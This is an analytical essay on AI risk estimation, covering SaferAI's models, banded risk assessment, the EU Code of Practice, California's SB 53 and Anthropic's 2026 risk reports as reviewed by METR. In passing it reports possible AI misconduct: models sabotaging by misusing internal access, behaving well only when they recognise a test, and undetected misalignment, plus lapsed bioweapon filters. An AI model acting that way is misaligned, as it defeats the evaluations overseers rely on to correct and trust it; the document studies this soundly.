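SaferAI's models hold defences constant and include only known kinds of attack, so they can leave out the beliefs that most affect an expert's forecast. Suppose two experts give identical answers about attackers, attempts, success and losses, and the model calculates that damage will triple. The first expects damage to rise by only a fifth, because companies will respond with better backups. The second expects it to grow tenfold, because AI will make possible a new kind of attack that hits thousands of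 companies at once. Neither can enter this belief in the model, so they appear to agree on a figure that both think is wrong. In the water-supply example, by contrast, two assessors agreed on the total and the steps revealed their disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reasonably answered that experts may give different totals because they are picturing different events. A narrow question at least gets them to estimate the same thing. An explicit model also shows where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. The researchers cited older research in which breaking up a question improved people's estimates, but admitted that the finding might not apply to their kind of model and that recombining the pieces could cancel out the gain. Murray and colleagues had already warned in their methodology that experts who estimate small components may each imagine a different mechanism, so that the combined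 answer describes no coherent attack.

The two sides largely agree on what to do next. SaferAI wants to ask for direct estimates as well and use them to find unrealistic parts of the model, but says it hasn't had the time or money. One more question would add little work for experts already making 50 estimates. If their direct answers varied much more from expert to expert than the totals calculated from their narrow answers, Roger's criticism would look right, at least for that scenario. The comparison wouldn't show which answers were more accurate.

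### Reporting risk in bands

Another group, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, adapted PRA to AI with much less precise numbers in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). In their method, assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the world. They imagine how each item could lead to harm, either because the system does something dangerous well or because it does something useful badly. They then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a standard table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

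The likelihood bands are wide. The top band runs from odds of 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10, and the bottom covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. They also favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Breadth addresses a weakness of SaferAI's approach, since nine detailed scenarios can leave out most of what might go wrong. Murray and colleagues reply that a broad search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

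Bands can misrank risks for the same reasons as the risk matrices discussed in connection with the Nimrod. The overall result is the highest level that any scenario receives, which keeps a severe danger from disappearing into an average but ignores how many dangers there are. Ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance that at least one will happen. That combined risk belongs in the top band, even though each route on its own belongs in a lower one. The framework's output includes a count of scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

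When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This rule is meant to avoid underestimating the risk, but larger teams will tend to report a higher risk for the same system. NASA's Apollo analysts also preferred cautious figures, and their totals were so pessimistic that the agency stopped using the method.

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework requires assessors to record their assumptions, evidence and doubts for every scenario. Experts who reviewed the framework particularly liked this requirement and the way scenarios are broken into steps, neither of which needs a likelihood band. The bands are more useful for comparing one system with another, or with an earlier version of itself, but only if different teams would put the same scenario in the same band. There was little evidence on whether they would, because the spreadsheet that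 implements the framework was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

### What would count as a check

SaferAI had not compared its models with real incidents when it published them. Such comparisons are difficult because victims often keep attacks quiet, criminals don't publish their failures, and different sources give very different figures for the same thing. In 2026, a paper by Jackson and colleagues, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, still listed validation among the least developed parts of the field. Four of its eleven authors work at SaferAI, so the people building these models accept that the problem is serious. Validation may also get harder as criminals use AI for more of their work, because nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it.

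Parts of a model can be tested sooner. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing experts' estimates with the results of trials in which only some novices get help from an AI system. These trials are much better for checking claims of large effects than small ones. If AI raised the success rate at one stage from 25% to 33%, roughly what the pilot's experts estimated for the systems of the time, researchers would need about 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. For a rise from 25% to 50%, they would need only about 60 per group. The trials also can't include elite state hackers.

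The workshop's participants also discussed building several models with different structures and comparing the results. If the models give different totals but all rank the same safeguard first, a company may have enough to act on. This is a sensible use of rough numbers, as the reactor study's finding about small leaks showed, but the models have to be truly independent. Two teams that use the same benchmarks, the same list of attack stages and the same few experts could easily make the same mistake.

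Some participants thought very detailed models could create a false sense of accuracy when the data are this thin. They also suggested treating many current totals as lower bounds, since the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. SaferAI's totals may not even be lower bounds, because its models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the missing scenarios lower them, so the totals could be too high or too low.

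Much of the workshop's agenda concerns how to oversee and maintain the models. Jackson and colleagues want independent reviewers, and say an organisation that helps a developer build a model shouldn't later audit it. They suggest publishing a model's general structure while restricting details that could help attackers, and giving legal protection to people who report risks in good faith. They also want modellers to keep a list of every assumption and the evidence for it, which would work just as well for a model without probabilities. When new evidence undermines an assumption, they want modellers to revisit the model instead of waiting for a yearly review.

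## Risk estimates under the EU Code of Practice and in company risk reports

European rules now call for the largest AI developers to do the kind of risk modelling that SaferAI practises, but allow them to state the results in words rather than numbers. In several 2026 reports, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated its own risks in phrases such as "very low". Outside reviewers mostly agreed with the ratings but found some of the evidence weak. By August, Anthropic had revised one of its February ratings.

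### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, whose safety rules are set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

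Before releasing a model, a company has to identify the large-scale risks it could pose, write scenarios for each one, model them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Its methods must be at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define this phrase and that experts don't agree on which methods are best.

The drafters gave three examples of an acceptable estimate:

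| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros |

A company can therefore meet this requirement by describing the risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number, but it must model the risk first.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers it has defined in advance. It has to define these tiers by what a model can do, but including risk estimates in them is optional. A carefully modelled estimate might therefore have little influence on the decision, although CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, describes this step as comparing risk estimates with the tiers.

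The company also has to leave a safety margin that allows for weak tests, safeguards that fail and how accurate similar assessments have been. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

Two less prominent requirements may improve accuracy more. A company has to estimate when it will reach its next tier, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and give its assumptions. Anyone with access to the forecast dates can check them within a few years, and a company that keeps reaching tiers earlier than it expected would have good reason to widen its safety margin. The company also has to name foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, much like the last step of Heuer's method for intelligence analysts.

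### California's law and the White House commitments

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for probability.

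Developers can face fines for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This may encourage vague language, because a company's lawyers would find it easier to defend "low" than "one in 10,000".

The federal commitments of late 2026 concern who does the checking. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors will check.

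| | Legal force | Form of the risk estimate | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Probability and severity, in words or numbers | Independent evaluators, when required |
| SB 53 | Law | Summary of the company's assessment | Company discloses any outside evaluators' role |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | None reported | Outside auditors |

Under both the Code and SB 53, the developer chooses its own thresholds.

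### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a "very low" risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

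Even if all 16 people surveyed had said that the model couldn't do the job, and Anthropic had chosen them at random, as many as 17% of its staff might still have disagreed. In its original review, METR (2026) also criticised how the survey framed its questions and the lack of finer answer options, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

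METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but it shows that numerical evidence is useful even when the conclusion is in words, because a reviewer can recount 16 answers. METR would have had nothing to recount if Anthropic had written only that "staff generally doubted" the model's abilities.

If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. A regulator who relied on the report alone would have received false assurance, even though the conclusion was probably true.

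In another report on the same model, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, such as a model misusing its access to the company's own systems, as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed in its review but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

This is uncomfortably close to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", although METR stated it openly and had other evidence. A few weeks without incident, like forty accident-free years at a plant, are almost no evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, because some of its many users would probably have noticed if it could do something dramatically new.

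### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models it had developed up to mid-July. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating but raised it to reflect uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Senior staff had argued for and against the change.

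The new phrase shows which way the company's judgment moved but not how far. "Low" might mean twice or a hundred times the risk of "very low".

The argument behind the rating consists of many smaller claims, most with a verbal probability. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment across all kinds of situations. Anthropic gives four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

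Whether these four lines add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the starting probability is 50%, and that each "unlikely" line alone would reduce it to 30% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 40%. If the lines are independent, the combined probability under Bayes' rule is about 7.5%, which American intelligence analysts would call "very unlikely" under their 2015 directive. But if all four could be wrong for the same reason, such as models behaving well whenever they recognise a test, the probability might stay near 30%, which is only "unlikely". Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its assessment.

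The implied risk also depends heavily on what the words mean. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, as in the directive, and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% to 8% chance of having such misalignment without adequate safeguards. If "very unlikely" means one in 10,000, the chance is one in 25,000. Even then, misaligned models might do no great harm, but hardly anyone would describe both chances with the same word.

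### From a risk threshold to a capability limit

Most company limits describe what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set capability limits. Companies would then rely mainly on these limits for decisions, because they can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate its risk.

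Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with a bigger role for the state. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset thresholds before allowing a release.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most $50 million a year to fraud losses. Risk modellers estimate the added loss for AI models with different scores on a test of fraud skills, and think each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

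| Test score | Best estimate of added loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $15 million | $5–45 million |
| 60% | $45 million | $15–135 million |
| 80% | $140 million | $47–420 million |

Using the best estimates, the regulator would set the limit at a score of about 60%. This is better than picking 60% just because it sounds reasonable, since anyone who disagrees can challenge either the $50 million figure or the estimates. A company that picks a capability limit without such a model has also accepted some expected harm, but hasn't worked out how much.

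The table also illustrates the main objection, which is that the estimate hardly narrows the choice of limit. A cautious regulator would use the top of each range and set the limit at about 40%, while a company eager to release its model could use the bottom and argue for 80%. Once someone has chosen 60%, engineers may treat it as a measured safety limit and forget the uncertainty behind it. Assuming a threefold error either way is also optimistic, since teams assessing the same industrial plants have disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

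A capability limit also needs a test that can detect when a model reaches it. Anthropic said in August that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements. Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail, but this is harder for general-purpose AI because people use it for almost anything. An estimate of added fraud losses, for example, leaves out harms unrelated to fraud, which may be the model's worst.

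Others prefer red lines, which Jackson and colleagues trace partly to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. A government that draws a red line forbids something outright, whether its probability is 1% or 0.1%. But officials would still have to judge whether a particular AI system had crossed the line, and that judgment could be as uncertain as a probability estimate.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements with probabilities. They want the same for AI. But engineers barely understand the inner workings of AI systems and can't yet guarantee much about them, so they would have to rely on probabilities more than they do in a nuclear plant.

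### Missing scenarios and moving limits

The developer decides which dangers to assess, which could create false assurance. One important omission is already documented. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but between May 2025 and April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers.

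The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic wrote in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since changed the rating in that report from "very low" to "low".

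To look for misuse, Anthropic had another Claude model search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, but most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found nothing clearly concerning, but they couldn't tell from these how many harmful conversations the search had missed.

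Anthropic seems not to have known about the gap, so this isn't evidence that it chose its scenarios to get a better rating. Like the compilers of the Nimrod safety case, it was counting on a safeguard that wasn't there. A numerical estimate would have had the same fault. Anthropic sensibly concluded from the discovery that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought.

A developer can also give false assurance by adjusting an estimate until it falls below the limit, as Rae and colleagues described in other industries. Nobody has documented an AI developer doing this. But Anthropic has changed its limits, as NASA did when it found cracks in the shuttle's turbine blades. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.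 In August Anthropic wrote that its models might give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold.

Ziosi and colleagues write that in risk management an organisation usually sets its criteria during planning, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. Meeting the criteria means much less if a company can rewrite them after learning what its models can do. But there can be good reasons to rewrite a threshold. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good textbook, and a threshold that models cross too early is no use for deciding when to add the strongest protections. The record doesn't show which reason mattered most to Anthropic.

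Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy that took effect between late April and early July. Frequent revision may suit a fast-moving technology, but it makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to any particular promise.

Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating even though it believed its arguments supported the lower level. A company interested only in appearances would probably not have done so. Still, the rating seems to have had few consequences. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release its most capable internal model but wasn't slowing development broadly. If a legal limit separated "very low" from "low", the company would be under much more pressure to choose the lower rating.

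### A numerical threshold that people still dispute

One reply to critics of numerical thresholds is that companies can more easily reinterpret verbal ones when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" supports this. If the limit had been a number of expected deaths per year, Anthropic could still have raised it, but everyone would have seen by how much.

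Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that is only partly numerical. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than a faster increase in computing power.

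In August Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, thought the company had already met it.

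Such a dispute can easily happen even if everyone has the same data. Suppose AI systems now gain 18 points a year on some index of ability. If one side takes the fastest earlier period to be one with gains of 8 points a year, progress is 2.25 times as fast and the company has crossed the threshold. If the other side picks a period with gains of 10 points a year, progress is only 1.8 times as fast and the company has not crossed it. With a number, the two sides argue about which period is the right baseline instead of what "dramatic" means. That is an improvement, because they can publish their baselines and work out how much of the disagreement comes from them.

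But a precise number can also be hard to correct. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Anyone with the training records can check this, so the threshold is much harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "the most advanced models". The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, most of them far behind the frontier, and asked the Commission to update it.

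### Auditing as ritual

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the rapid spread of auditing in Britain. Power observed that auditors were increasingly checking an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. An auditor might confirm that a hospital had a procedure for reviewing its surgeons' results without learning whether the surgeons were any good.

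An organisation may set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which Power called decoupling. Or the audit may change the work too much, as people concentrate on whatever the auditors can measure, which he called colonisation. In both cases the audit can reassure outsiders without giving them much information about quality. When an audit misses a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

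His account is mostly a prediction when applied to AI. The White House commitments fit it closely because they concern internal controls. Auditors could truthfully report that a company has a safety team, keeps records and follows its own policy, even if nobody has asked whether its newest model is dangerous. The EU's AI Office could have the same problem if it has too few experts to question what companies send it. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people, and said that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

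One episode in Anthropic's August report partly resembles a ritual. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Claude called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, including that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

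The check found a fault that remained in the report, but Anthropic published the criticisms, so a careful reader could allow for them. A company that wanted only reassurance would have left them out. A separate problem, also noted in the model's review, is whether a Claude model can be trusted to review claims about Claude models.

METR's reviews look much less like Power's rituals, because METR questioned the evidence and sometimes rejected it. But its access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

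Anthropic provided far more information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about the risk. The concern about competitors is legitimate, but readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgment, much as they previously relied on Anthropic's.

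### Ranges, assumptions and independent estimates

Supporters of quantification usually suggest publishing ranges instead of single figures. In the fraud example, a range of $15 million to $135 million shows the uncertainty that a single figure of $45 million hides, but it protects people only if a rule specifies which end companies must base their decisions on. The Code's safety margin could provide that rule if the regulator required companies to use the upper end. Otherwise, a company can publish a wide range and base its decision on the middle.

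Publishing assumptions may help more, and it works equally well when risks are described in words. If Anthropic's February report had stated that "the biological filters check all traffic", any engineer who worked on the contractor platforms could have objected. The statement would have to be that specific, because nobody would have spotted a mistake in "appropriate safeguards are in place". Some assumptions would have to stay private to avoid helping attackers, but the company could still share them with its staff. In the Nimrod case, most of the people who knew how crews actually used the hot pipe had never heard of the aircraft's safety case.

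Independent estimates address a different weakness, which is that developers control their own assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an outside group, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each company rates itself, one company's "low" might be another's "very low". A single assessor can apply the same standard to all four, but one mistaken assumption could then affect every rating. Regulators would therefore learn more from two teams that worked separately and compared findings only afterwards.

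The EU already has most of the powers it needs to test these safeguards, because companies that follow the Code must send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports. The Office could ask a few companies to estimate the same risk in words and as a numerical range, and have outside teams estimate that risk separately. That would extend Friedman's comparison of words and numbers to reports from companies that want approval.
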